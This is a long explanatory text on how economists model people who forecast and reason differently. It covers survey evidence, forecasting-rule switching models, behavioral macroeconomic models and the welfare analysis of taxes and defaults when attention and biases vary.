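Households may lose very little by forecasting interest rates with a simple rule, but they do not all use the same one. An economist who drops the assumption of rational expectations has to work out which rules people use, how many people use each one, and whether they switch when a rule forecasts badly.

### Who forecasts well

Finland tests almost all its young men when they start military service, usually at 19 or 20. The test has 120 questions on shapes, numbers and words, and the army converts the result into a score from 1 to 9. *IQ, Expectations, and Choice* (D'Acunto, Hoang and colleagues, 2019) matches these scores to a monthly survey that asked people how much prices would rise over the next 12 months. Between 2001 and 2015, men with the lowest score missed the true figure by 4.3 percentage points on average, and men with the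 highest score by about 2. Inflation averaged only 1.66 percent in those years, so even the best group forecast badly.

These errors do not cancel out. The men expected inflation of 2.5 percent on average, about 0.8 points too high, and men with lower scores gave higher forecasts. Income and education explain little of this pattern. The size of the accuracy gap between high and low scorers depends on the comparison. After controlling for income, education, age and other characteristics, men in the top four scores were only 0.24 points more accurate than men in the bottom five, while the published version reports that the errors of high scorers were 50 percent lower than those of other men.

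Low scorers were also less consistent. In the 1990s the survey questioned the same people every six months. A high scorer's forecast at one interview helped to predict his next one, but a low scorer's did not. Low scorers' forecasts fitted no existing theory of how people forecast, and D'Acunto and colleagues conclude that with them "anything goes".

The men also differed in how they used their forecasts. If prices are about to rise faster, money in the bank will lose value faster, which is a reason to buy a fridge now. High scorers who expected inflation to rise were about 4 percent more likely than other high scorers to call it a good time for large purchases. Low scorers showed no such link, even those with high incomes or accurate forecasts. Correcting their forecasts would therefore probably not be enough to make them act as standard models predict.

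Among men with a degree in economics or business, the differences between high and low scorers almost disappeared. This suggests that people can learn the reasoning, although men who choose those degrees may differ from others in ways the survey did not measure. The army's test measures cognitive ability, not cognitive style, so it can't separate low scorers who couldn't work out what inflation meant for their purchases from those who could have but never tried.

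### Which rules fit people's answers

Branch (2004), in *The Theory of Rationally Heterogeneous Expectations*, looked for three forecasting rules in about 130,000 answers that American households gave to a University of Michigan survey between 1977 and 1993. Naive forecasters expect the latest monthly inflation rate to continue. Adaptive forecasters move their previous forecast 21.6 percent of the way towards the latest rate, so someone who expected 4 percent and sees 9 percent now expects about 5.1 percent. The most sophisticated forecasters use a statistical model that also includes unemployment, interest rates and the growth of the money supply.

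Branch treated each answer as the result of one of the rules plus random error, and estimated how common each rule was with a kind of finite mixture model. With fixed shares, about 48 percent of households use the statistical model, 45 percent are adaptive and 7 percent are naive. The mixture model fitted better when he let the shares change, and rules lost users after forecasting badly. Allowing for a standing preference for some rules also improved the fit. The theory he was testing treats such preferences as costs and predicts the highest costs for sophisticated rules, but he estimated the lowest cost for the statistical model. He interprets this as a predisposition that people overcome only when their usual rule does badly enough.

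The evidence that people use these particular rules is weaker than it looks. The standard deviation is 12.7 percentage points for the survey answers and about 12.4 for the random error in Branch's model, so the rules account for only about 5 percent of the variance. Each person also answered the survey at most twice, so it can show that a rule became less common but gives little information about who stopped using it.

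### Paying for a better forecast

The theory behind Branch's study comes from Brock and Hommes's *A Rational Route to Randomness* (1997). They model a market for a crop that takes a year to grow, so farmers must decide how much to plant before they know the price. A farmer can either expect the price to be the same as last year's, which is free, or pay for a forecast that is always right. The payment can represent the time and effort of working out the forecast.

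After each harvest, farmers compare the profits from the two methods. The share who pay for the accurate forecast next year is

1 / (1 + e^(−sensitivity × (gain − cost))),

where the gain is the extra profit that the accurate forecast would have brought this year, and sensitivity measures how strongly farmers respond to a difference in profit. If the sensitivity is 5, the gain 0.3 and the cost 0.2, the share is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62 percent. With a sensitivity of 0, farmers ignore profits and split evenly. With a sensitivity of 50, more than 99 percent choose the accurate forecast.

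Suppose buyers want 18.5 − 0.5 × price and farmers grow 1.35 × the price they expect. If everyone expects a price of 10, farmers grow 13.5, buyers want 13.5, and the price is 10. If farmers expect slightly more than 10, they grow too much and the price falls below 10, so their decisions are strategic substitutes. Naive farmers respond only to last year's price. After a low price they plant too little, the price jumps, and the next year they plant too much.

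In this example, the accurate forecast raises profit by 0.675 times the square of the change in price since last year, so it adds nothing when the price stays the same and a lot when the price changes sharply. The table starts from a price of 10.10, with 1 percent of farmers paying for the accurate forecast. The forecast costs 1 and the sensitivity is 5, as in an example in Hommes (2005), *Heterogeneous Agent Models*.

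| Year | Price | Gain from the accurate forecast | Share who buy it for next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.74 | 0.09 | 1% |
| 2 | 10.68 | 0.61 | 12% |
| 3 | 8.78 | 2.44 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 1% |

At first almost all the farmers are naive, and the price swings grow. By the third year the naive farmers are losing so much that nearly all of them buy the accurate forecast, and the price returns almost exactly to 10. The forecast isn't worth buying in a calm market, so farmers stop buying it. Each year the small remaining gap becomes about 2.6 times as large and changes sign. By year 11 the price is 0.12 too low, and the large swings are about to start again.

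The market settles down if the accurate forecast is free, or if supply responds less strongly to price than demand does. Otherwise it settles only if farmers' sensitivity to profits is low enough, below about 0.77 in this example. Farmers who are quicker to choose the more profitable method therefore make the market less stable. Brock and Hommes proved that when sensitivity is high, prices can become chaotic, meaning that they never exactly repeat a pattern and a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different path.

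The result depends on which rules the economist lets farmers choose from. Branch (2002), in *Local convergence properties of a cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations*, added adaptive farmers, who forecast from several past prices. If their rule is free to use and gives enough weight to older prices, it can stabilise an otherwise unstable market.

In a share market, traders' forecasts tend to move the price in the direction they predict. Hommes describes a market in which today's price equals the average forecast of next year's price plus the dividend, discounted at the interest rate. If a share pays 5 a year and the interest rate is 5 percent, it is worth 100. If half the traders expect a price of 110 next year and the other half expect 100, the price today is (105 + 5)/1.05, or about 104.8. The price rises as the optimists expected, and more traders adopt their method.

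### Fixed groups in a whole economy

The easiest way to put such differences into a model of a whole economy is to fix the share of each group. For example, half of households might plan more purchases when they expect higher inflation and half might not, roughly as in Finland. The economist then has to solve only two decision rules and can study how the groups affect each other.

Fixed shares are a good approximation if people rarely change their habits, but they can give badly wrong predictions if people switch. In the crop market, about 17 percent of farmers buy the accurate forecast in an average year. A model with the share fixed at 17 percent would predict price swings that grow by half every year without end. With the share fixed at 32 percent or more, it would predict that the price always returns to 10. Neither happens when farmers can switch.

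The shares may also change with policy, which is Lucas's objection again. D'Acunto and colleagues suggest that central banks should explain why a forecast matters for a household's decisions, not just publish the forecast. If such explanations worked, they would move people from one group to the other, and the old shares would no longer apply.

### Households that expect too little change

Economists can also keep the heterogeneous-agent model and change how its households forecast. *A Behavioral New Keynesian Model* (Gabaix, 2016) introduced a way to change forecasts with one extra number. Under what Gabaix calls cognitive discounting, people expect the economy to be closer to normal than a rational forecaster would, and the further ahead they look, the closer to normal they expect it to be. If the number is 0.85 per quarter and average income will be 10 percent above normal in two years,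 these households expect it to be 0.85⁸ × 10, or 2.7 percent, above normal.

This household may care a lot about the future but expects it to look like the present norm, unlike an impatient household (one with a low discount factor), which expects the full 10 percent but cares less about it.

Pfäuti and Seyrich (2022), in *A Behavioral Heterogeneous Agent New Keynesian Model*, put households of this kind into a HANK model to address the exaggerated effects of promised interest rate cuts. In many models, a promise to cut rates in a few years raises spending today at least as much as an immediate cut, because households foresee the boom and start spending early. In reality, such promises have much weaker effects. Adding differences in wealth can make the problem worse. When the people with the highest MPCs also gain most in a boom, an immediate cut becomes more powerful, as the evidence suggests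 it should be. But a promised cut becomes more powerful too, because households worry less about running out of cash in future and save less now. If households expect only part of the boom, the promise has less effect on spending today, while the immediate cut remains as powerful.

They cite a survey experiment in which Roth and colleagues told households what interest rates the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, intended to set. The households adjusted their own forecasts by only about half as much as the announcement implied. This is good evidence of some underreaction, but it doesn't show that the underreaction grows with distance in the way the model assumes.

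The same habit makes inflation harder to control after a fall in productivity. The central bank raises interest rates and should keep them high for a while, but households underestimate future rates and cut their spending too little. The extra demand raises the incomes of people with high MPCs, who spend most of the extra income. Inflation rises more than twice as much as in a model without unequal exposure or cognitive discounting. In the latest version, Pfäuti and Seyrich (2026) attribute the largest part of the increase to the combination of the two, rather than to either alone. After a lasting change in demand, however, unequal exposure amplifies the change while cognitive discounting dampens it.

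Pfäuti and Seyrich also let households differ in how strongly they discount. In their survey data, people with higher incomes were slightly more rational, and building this into the model barely changed the results. The main conclusions also held when one group was fully rational. An economist using this model needs to know the average size of the mistake but can mostly ignore who makes it. This helps because an average is much easier to measure than a person's lasting style.

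Evans, Li and McGough (2022), in *Local rationality*, also find that mistakes and differences in wealth matter more together. Their households know how to respond to changes in their own income, but have to learn from experience how to respond to changes in the whole economy. Economists have long known that standard models make total consumption too smooth:

| Model | Variability of consumption relative to output |
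|---|---|
| One rational agent | 0.32 |
| One agent who learns | 0.32 to 0.34 |
| Many rational households | 0.36 |
| Many households that learn | 0.50 |
| Actual data | 0.50 |

Households that learn give too much weight to their past. Someone who was poor in an earlier recession and is now rich still reacts to a new recession as pessimistically as a poor person would, and cuts spending more than necessary. Rich households do much of the spending, so total spending falls further. The exact match is less impressive because Evans and colleagues could choose how quickly households forget. With very slow forgetting, the figure is 0.70. But no speed of learning brought the single-agent model anywhere near 0.50.

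### Simulating every firm

An agent-based model simulates each person or firm on a computer. Each follows its own rule as they interact, and the economy need not be in equilibrium. The economist does not have to solve anybody's planning problem, so people can differ in as many ways as the computer can handle.

*Rational Heuristics?* (Dosi, Napoletano and colleagues, 2020) uses such a model to test whether better forecasting helps. The model economy has 250 firms and 10 banks. Firms invent new technology, borrow, hire and sometimes go bankrupt, and those selling to consumers have to forecast their own sales. A firm that overestimates its sales is left with unsold goods, and one that underestimates them loses customers.

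Suppose a firm sold 100 units two periods ago and 110 in the last one, having forecast 100. Here is what five simple rules predict for the next period if the whole economy has grown by 2 percent:

| Rule | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Naive: the same as last time | 110 |
| Adaptive: correct 65 percent of the last error | 106.5 |
| Weak trend: add 40 percent of the last change | 114 |
| Strong trend: add 130 percent of the last change | 123 |
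| Anchor: grow by the average of the firm's growth and the economy's | 116.6 |

Dosi and colleagues first gave every firm the naive rule, then tried the others and let firms switch towards whichever had recently forecast best. The more complicated rules produced larger forecast errors and did little to improve the economy. Next they had firms re-estimate a forecasting equation whenever new data arrived, as a statistician would. The economy did considerably worse, with higher unemployment, more violent booms and recessions, and slower long-run growth. When firms could choose between this method and simple rules, they chose the simple rules, and their preference was stronger when the economy's structure changed more often.

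This is partly because sales depend on wages. Workers in the model spend everything they earn, so when firms forecast high sales, they hire more people, who then buy more. Forecasts are therefore complements, and a shared error reinforces itself. Technology also changes often, so a method that relies heavily on old data will fit patterns that no longer hold. A single firm might gain from a sophisticated method if all the others remained naive, but the gain disappears when every firm adopts it.

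The accurate forecast in the crop market had the opposite effect, because it was always right by assumption and calmed prices whenever enough farmers bought it. Dosi and colleagues' firms can buy more sophisticated forecasts, but these aren't guaranteed to be accurate. Their result shows that economists can't assume the more sophisticated forecasters in a population have a stabilising effect without checking how their forecasts affect what they are forecasting. It comes from one artificial economy, so it doesn't show that real firms would do best with naive forecasts.

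### Choosing among the rules

Two economists who assume rational expectations in the same model will usually get the same forecasts. But people can forecast badly in endless ways, and an economist who is free to pick any of them can produce almost any result. Christopher Sims called this the "wilderness of bounded rationality" in 1980, and it is still the main reason many economists keep assuming rational expectations despite the evidence against them. Moll's three criteria narrow the choice, but several forecasting rules can satisfy them equally well.

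Survey data can rule out some models. Branch rejected one in which everyone used the same forecasting rule and another in which the share of people using each rule never changed. But economists can only use a survey to compare the rules they thought to include. When Branch replaced the statistical model with actual future inflation plus random error, the estimated share of sophisticated forecasters dropped from about half to 11 percent and the share of adaptive forecasters rose to 89 percent, even though the survey answers were the same.

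Laboratory experiments help because the researcher knows exactly what information people had. In experiments that Anufriev and Hommes analysed, participants repeatedly forecast a price that depended on their own forecasts, and a handful of simple rules described how they forecast. Dosi and colleagues took four of their five rules from this work, including the figures of 65, 40 and 130 percent, and adapted the fifth, so they did not choose the numbers to suit their conclusion. They also varied the settings that control how firms switch between rules, and the results held. The weak point is applying rules from a simple laboratory market to firms forecasting their sales in an economy that keeps changing.

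Economists often defend agent-based models by showing that they reproduce many known facts, such as occasional deep recessions and a few very large firms among many small ones. Dosi and colleagues' model does this well with the naive rule and with the other simple rules, so matching those facts supports the model as a whole but doesn't help us decide how firms forecast.

A more demanding test is to fit the model to some years and predict others. Branch's study does not quite do this. He tuned his rules to inflation from 1947 to 1999, so his households in 1978 were using weights based partly on the next two decades of data. He got similar results when he re-estimated the statistical model as new data arrived, which removes much of that problem, but he still judged the models by how well they fitted the survey answers used to estimate them.

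Dosi and colleagues chose not to compare how well different versions of their model perform. They argue that a model that fits past data closely can still predict worse, and that predicting a crisis matters more than being slightly more accurate in normal years. Both points are reasonable, but they support a different comparison, in which each version has to predict crises left out of the data used to fit it. Without that test, a reader can't tell whether the simple rules describe how firms behave or merely suit this model.

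The fitted numbers can also depend on the rest of the model. *Behavioral New Keynesian Models* (2021) finds that a model with rational expectations needs a large, possibly unrealistic, amount of short-sightedness (cognitive discounting) to explain the data. An economist who uses an estimate of cognitive discounting from one model in another, where people learn differently, may therefore be counting the same mistake twice.

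Some researchers now let a language model make each simulated person's decisions instead of writing rules for them. The model reads a description of the person's age, wage, savings and recent history, then decides whether they work and how much they spend. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation*, found that the members of such populations become more alike over long runs. To save computation, these programs regularly condense each person's history into a short summary, which removes the details that made people different. They measured variety as the effective number of distinct members divided by the actual number. In a system that used plain summaries, it was 28.5 percent after 50 periods and 18.5 percent after 200. To reduce this loss, they store three numbers for each person, including a loss weight, and update them with a fixed formula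 instead of the language model. Variety then fell only from 61.2 to 57.8 percent. However, half of their measure of variety comes from those same three numbers, and the formula adds random changes to the loss weight, so part of the improvement is built in. A fairer test would compare only what the simulated people do, at both the start and the end of the run.

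## Judging welfare and policy when people reason differently

A model with several kinds of people can predict who will turn down a savings product and who will overlook a tax. A government that wants to help them also has to know what is good for them. Economists usually infer this from people's choices, which works for Marta, who did the sum before declining the friend's offer. Jonas declined out of dread. He may have made a mistake, or he may care more about losing 10 than other people do.

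### When a different answer is a mistake

Psychologists have the same problem when people break the textbook rules of logic and probability, because either the people reason badly or the rule doesn't fit the question. In 2000, Keith Stanovich and Richard West proposed using differences between people to decide which. They relied on Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's idea that the better people understand a sound rule, the more readily they accept it. If a rule is right for a question, more able people should follow it more often.

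One of their tests used a question about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice as a student. People rank several statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Of 150 students, 81 percent ranked it higher. These students averaged 82 points lower on the American university admissions test than those who avoided the error.

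| Question | Textbook answer | Admissions test scores of students who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Is Linda more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller? | Bank teller | Higher |
| Should your choice between two health programmes change if a leaflet counts deaths instead of lives saved? | No | Higher |
| 15 percent of cabs are blue. A witness who is right 80 percent of the time says a cab was blue. How likely is that? | 41 percent | Lower |
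| 1 person in 1,000 has a disease. A test finds every case but also flags 5 percent of healthy people. How likely is someone who tests positive to have it? | 2 percent | Lower |

The textbook answer to the cab question is that a cab the witness calls blue has a 12 in 29 chance of being blue. Of 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue, but also 17 of the 85 green ones. Yet the students who trusted the witness or the medical test were the abler ones, and explaining the textbook answer changed few minds. The wording may be partly responsible, since the pattern partly reversed when the researchers removed the phrase "false positive rate" from the disease question. Comparing abler and less able people can therefore show that either a rule or a question is flawed, but not which.

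Ability also explains only part of the errors. The Psychologist's *What intelligence tests miss* puts the correlation between intelligence and many reasoning tasks of this kind at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. At 0.30, about 600 of every 1,000 people in the upper half on intelligence would be in the upper half on reasoning. More than half of the most able quarter of Stanovich and West's students got the Linda question wrong. After the researchers allowed for ability, students who did badly on one task still tended to do badly on others, and questionnaires about thinking style helped to predict which students did badly. So thinking style seems to matter apart from ability.

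A weakness of the method is that students with high test scores have probably had the most practice with textbook rules, so their agreement with the textbook may partly reflect their schooling.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argues in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (2012, first published in 1981) that the rules of good reasoning rest on ordinary people's intuitions, so experiments can't show that ordinary people lack the ability to reason well. He attributes errors to lapses, such as inattention, or to experimenters who apply the wrong rule. His argument is a fair warning against trusting the experimenter too quickly, but it implies that a widespread way of thinking can almost never be wrong. He also treats ordinary people as if they agreed. On most of the disputed questions, some people give the textbook answer, and Stanovich and West set out to learn who those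 people were.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991) that most of the so-called errors don't violate probability theory. Researchers count them as errors, he argues, because they overlook the difference between the probability of a single event and a frequency. In an interview with The Psychologist, he said that he and Ralph Hertwig tested this by asking people to imagine 100 women like Linda and say how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. The error of judging "feminist bank teller" more probable than "bank teller" more or less disappeared.

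Stanovich and West found the same improvement when they asked about frequencies, and the gap between more and less able students shrank or vanished. This partly supports both sides. Most people can apply the rule, as Gigerenzer says, but many would also withdraw their answer to the original question if they saw it differently. Gigerenzer also worries that researchers' belief in stable biases has helped to justify government paternalism.

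### Tastes and correctable mistakes

For policy, it is useful to know whether people would change their choice if they understood it better. Studies of the two health programmes suggest that many would. People who had to give reasons or take more time were less influenced by whether the description counted deaths or lives saved. Their original choices were inconsistent by their own standards, so a government has little reason to defer to those choices.

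Slovic and Tversky studied a rule of expected utility theory that many people break. If two options lead to the same result in some event, the rule requires people to ignore that event when choosing between them. Slovic and Tversky showed participants an argument for the rule and an argument against it. Participants found the argument against it at least as convincing and did not tend to change their choices. An economist who calls these people mistaken is imposing a standard that they have considered and rejected.

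Jonas could go through the same procedure, in which someone shows him the possible results of the friend's offer, with an argument for accepting and one for declining. If he says he would have accepted had he thought about it, his refusal was a mistake. If he still declines, an economist should count his dread of losing 10 like any other harm to him. He should hear both arguments because people may otherwise agree with whoever is explaining. The procedure is too slow for a whole population, but a researcher could use it on a sample to estimate how many refusals are mistakes and how many come from dread of the loss.

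People's finances offer another clue about which biases are mistakes and which are tastes. In an earlier version of their study, Stango and Zinman found that people with one standard deviation more biases were in 22 to 30 percent worse financial condition on objective measures, and 26 to 43 percent worse by their own account, after controlling for income, patience, cognitive skills and other characteristics. Biases in preferences, such as loss aversion, did not drive this result. Stango and Zinman regard these as less clearly harmful than biased expectations, misread prices or limited attention. The result fits the distinction between tastes and mistakes, although money trouble may also cause some of the biases by taking up people's attention.

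### A representative agent who disagrees with everyone

Even when nobody makes mistakes, a representative agent that perfectly predicts a population's choices can be a poor guide to what is good for it. In an example by Jerison that Kirman cites, two people with fairly ordinary preferences each receive a fixed share of total income, and the representative agent's preference is the opposite of both of theirs.

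Clara and Felix each have income y, and a cheese always costs 1. Clara spends 10 on bread whatever it costs and the rest on cheese, which is the best choice for someone whose utility is cheese + 10 × ln(bread). Felix wants exactly 10 cheeses and then as many loaves as he can afford, so his utility is the number of loaves. Together they spend 10 + (y − 10) = y on bread and y on cheese. A single shopper with their combined income and utility bread × cheese would also split the money equally, so that shopper's purchases match the pair's at every bread price, as long as y is at least 10.

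| | Bread costs 1, each person has 12 | Bread costs 10, each person has 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Clara buys | 10 loaves, 2 cheeses | 1 loaf, 27 cheeses |
| Clara's utility | 25.0 | 27.0 |
| Felix buys | 2 loaves, 10 cheeses | 2.7 loaves, 10 cheeses |
| Felix's utility | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Together they buy | 12 loaves, 12 cheeses | 3.7 loaves, 37 cheeses |
| Representative agent's utility | 144 | 137 |

Clara and Felix both prefer the second situation, but their representative agent prefers the first. A government that used this agent to judge a reform leading from the first situation to the second would reject a change they both want.

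The contradiction arises because totals don't show who gains and who loses as prices change. To make up for a small rise in the price of bread, the representative agent needs extra income equal to the rise times the number of loaves the pair buys. Clara and Felix split that income equally but don't buy equal amounts of bread. While bread is cheap, Clara buys more of it, so her half is too small and Felix's is larger than he needs. Once bread costs more than about 2.8, Felix buys more and the position reverses. One person's gain in money always equals the other's loss, so the two cancel in the total. But Felix gains money when bread is cheap and loses money when it is expensive, so he can end up with more loaves even though he loses more money than he gains. Clara comes out ahead as well, because she gains more money than she loses and spends the extra on cheese, whose price is constant.

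An economist can partly guard against this by checking whether the population could have afforded its second total basket in the first situation. If everyone prefers what they have in the second situation, nobody could have afforded it in the first, or they would have bought it. The total must then have been unaffordable too, as it was for the pair, who had 24 when their second basket would have cost 40.7 at the first prices. So if a population could have afforded the second total basket but bought the first, at least one person prefers the first situation. Comparisons are riskier when the two baskets were never affordable in the same situation, and large reforms often require such comparisons.

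### Why the average mistake is not enough

An economist might accept that people make mistakes and still model them with one agent who makes the average mistake. American sales tax is a good test of this approach because shops leave it off the price tag and add it at the till. *Attention Variation and Welfare* (Taubinsky and Rees-Jones, 2018) measured how much shoppers take the tax into account, using 2,998 people from the 45 states that have one.

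The shoppers saw 20 household products online, such as cleaning supplies, and moved a slider to the highest price tag they would accept for each. One group faced no tax, another the usual tax in their city, and a third group three times that tax. Everyone then went through the products again without tax. About a quarter of the people who started received a budget of $20. The researchers carried out one of the 40 decisions for each of these people and shipped any product the person had bought.

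Someone who accepts a price tag of at most $10 without tax and $9.80 with an 80-cent tax has lowered the price by a quarter of the tax, so that person's attention is 25 percent. The group that never faced a tax also lowered its prices the second time, by 42 cents on average, so the researchers corrected the other groups' results for this drift. Average attention was 25 percent with the usual tax and 48 percent with the triple tax. Ignorance of the tax rate doesn't explain the low figures, since 85 percent of shoppers knew their city's rate to within one percentage point. The researchers left out the 29 percent of people who misunderstood the instructions. Including them lowers the averages to about 11 and 29 percent, but attention is still clearly higher with the triple tax.

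To see why the average is not enough, suppose a product costs $10 to make and sells for $10 plus a $1 tax. Its value to 100 shoppers is spread evenly between $10 and $11. When a shopper stops buying because of the tax, society loses the difference between the product's value to them and the $10 it costs to make. The tax is not a loss to society, because the government receives it. But a shopper who overlooks the tax may pay $11 for something worth $10.20 to them, and regret it.

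| | Shoppers who stop buying | Loss to society | Loss to shoppers who overpay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone attends fully | 100 | $50.00 | 0 |
| Everyone attends 25 percent | 25 | $3.13 | $28.13 |
| A quarter attend fully, the rest not at all | 25 | $12.50 | $37.50 |

If every shopper gives the tax 25 percent of their full attention, it deters only the 25 shoppers who value the product at less than $10.25, and each loses about 12 cents on average. If a quarter of shoppers attend to the tax fully and the rest ignore it, it also deters 25 shoppers, but some of them value the product at nearly $11, and the average loss is 50 cents each.

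A person with attention θ responds to a tax t as if it were θt. The number of people the tax deters from buying is proportional to θt, and so is their average loss. The total loss is therefore proportional to θ²t², so the loss to society depends on the average of squared attention. That average is 0.25² = 0.0625 when everyone pays 25 percent attention, and 0.25 × 1² = 0.25, four times as much, when a quarter of people pay full attention and the rest ignore the tax. Sales and tax revenue are the same in both cases, so data on totals cannot distinguish them.

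Taubinsky and Rees-Jones needed to know how much shoppers' attention to a tax varies. Estimating it for each shopper didn't work, because most of the apparent variation was noise. They instead asked the shoppers who had faced a tax whether they would have chosen higher price tags without it. Among those with the usual tax, the 6 percent who said yes averaged about 110 percent attention, the 56 percent who said "maybe a little" averaged 44 percent, and the 38 percent who said no averaged roughly zero.

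From these groups the researchers calculated that the variance of attention is at least 0.132. The average of squared attention is the square of the average plus the variance, so it is at least 0.0625 + 0.132 = 0.19. A model with one representative agent with 25 percent attention therefore understates the loss by a factor of three or more. The factor is about 1.4 for the triple tax, where the average attention is higher and the variance smaller.

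A model with one representative agent is even less accurate when supply is fixed. Suppose a theatre has 75 seats and the government taxes tickets. If everyone attends to the tax equally, the ticket price falls until the theatre is full again, the same people go, and society loses nothing. If attention varies, some people who overlook the tax take seats from people who value the play more. In standard theory, the loss is still zero because the number of tickets sold hasn't changed.

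Attention also changes with the policy, as Lucas would have predicted. In the example with 100 shoppers per dollar of value, suppose the government triples the tax. If everyone's attention stays at 25 percent, the loss rises from $3.13 to $28.13, an increase of $25. If the higher tax raises attention to 50 percent, close to what the experiment found, the loss rises by about $109. The experiment may overstate this effect if the unusual tax surprised people, or understate it if they need time to change their habits.

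### Rules, defaults and targeting

Putting the tax on the price tag would save shoppers from overpaying, but in the table, full attention also raises the loss to society to $50. A government that only wants revenue may prefer the hidden tax, though its burden may fall more heavily on the poor, since Taubinsky and Rees-Jones found some evidence that people with low incomes are less attentive to such taxes.

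The case for a visible tax is stronger if the product harms others. Suppose the product sells for $10 and each unit causes $1 of pollution, so that anyone who values it at less than $11 should stop buying. If everyone takes account of 25 percent of a hidden tax, a $4 tax affects their choices as a visible $1 tax would, and exactly those people stop. If a quarter of buyers take full account of the tax and the rest ignore it, no hidden tax achieves this. The inattentive buyers don't respond to a tax of any size, and raising it above $1 only drives away attentive buyers who should have kept buying.

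Differences between people also affect how to judge a nudge, a change in presentation that leaves options and prices the same. Suppose a notice in the shop turned the mixed population into one where everyone is 25 percent attentive. Average sales would not change, so an evaluation based on them would find no effect, but the loss to society would fall by three quarters. A campaign that made more people fully attentive would look successful because it reduced sales, but it would increase that loss.

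Governments and employers choose among compulsory rules, defaults and measures aimed at people who reason in a particular way. How these options compare depends on the mix of people they apply to. In a pension scheme with 1,000 workers, for example, some read the forms and choose what suits them, while others never look.

| Workers | Number | Value of joining to each |
|---|---|---|
| Read the forms, and joining suits them | 400 | 200 |
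| Read the forms, and joining doesn't suit them | 300 | −100 |
| Never read the forms, and joining would suit them | 240 | 200 |
| Never read the forms, and joining wouldn't suit them | 60 | −100 |

Filling in a form takes a worker time and trouble valued at 5. If workers have to sign up, the scheme's total gain is 78,000.

| Policy | Total gain |
|---|---|
| Workers join only if they sign up | 78,000 |
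| Everyone has to join | 92,000 |
| The employer enrols everyone, and anyone may leave | 120,500 |
| The employer enrols those whom a test marks as non-readers, and the test is right 80 percent of the time | 111,700 |

Enrolling everyone by default does best because it helps the people who never look at the scheme and requires at most one form from everyone else. The compulsory rule does worse because it also forces 300 people to join even though they know the scheme doesn't suit them. Rules that only require clear information avoid this problem. For example, requiring banks to state risks as "12 customers in 100" would help people who find percentages confusing without restricting anyone's choices.

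The default has weaknesses that aren't reflected in the total. The 60 people it doesn't suit won't leave, so an employer who counts departures will think they are satisfied. Workers may also take the default as advice and save less than they would have chosen themselves. The employer must know what suits people whose choices don't show it. If joining suited only 60 of the 300 non-readers instead of 240, the default would produce 66,500, less than if everyone were left to sign up themselves.

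Defaults also do little for people like Jonas, who read the form and opt out because of dread. Suppose 150 of the 400 workers whom the scheme suits would do this. The default then produces 89,750, slightly less than making everyone join. Whether that justifies compulsion depends on whether the 150 would change their minds if they thought it through. If their dread is a taste, the scheme doesn't suit them, and forcing them to join makes them worse off.

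Targeting a policy by thinking style would spare people who don't need it, but it could misclassify many people. Stango and Zinman suggest that researchers could sort people by their number of biases, and their shortest set of questions takes less than two minutes. The count from the full set of questions had a correlation of 0.44 between rounds about three years apart. If the counts are jointly normally distributed, about 645 of every 1,000 people in the upper half in the first round would be there again in the second, so a programme that sorted people only once would soon treat many of them as the wrong type. People could also change their answers once they knew that a benefit depended on them, and some would object to their employer treating them differently because of how they think.

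In the pension example, a general default works better than targeting, even with a fairly accurate test, because the test misses a fifth of the non-readers and targeting saves the people who do read very little. Targeting would do better if mistaken enrollment were expensive to undo, as it might be with an investment that people can't sell quickly.

Even a simple announcement affects people differently. Baker and colleagues distinguish passive savers, who hardly notice most payments, from active spenders. A reminder that a tax refund is coming could help the savers plan but lead the spenders to spend the money sooner. These responses could partly cancel out in an average, so a government that tests such a reminder should follow the same people over several payments and report the results for each type.
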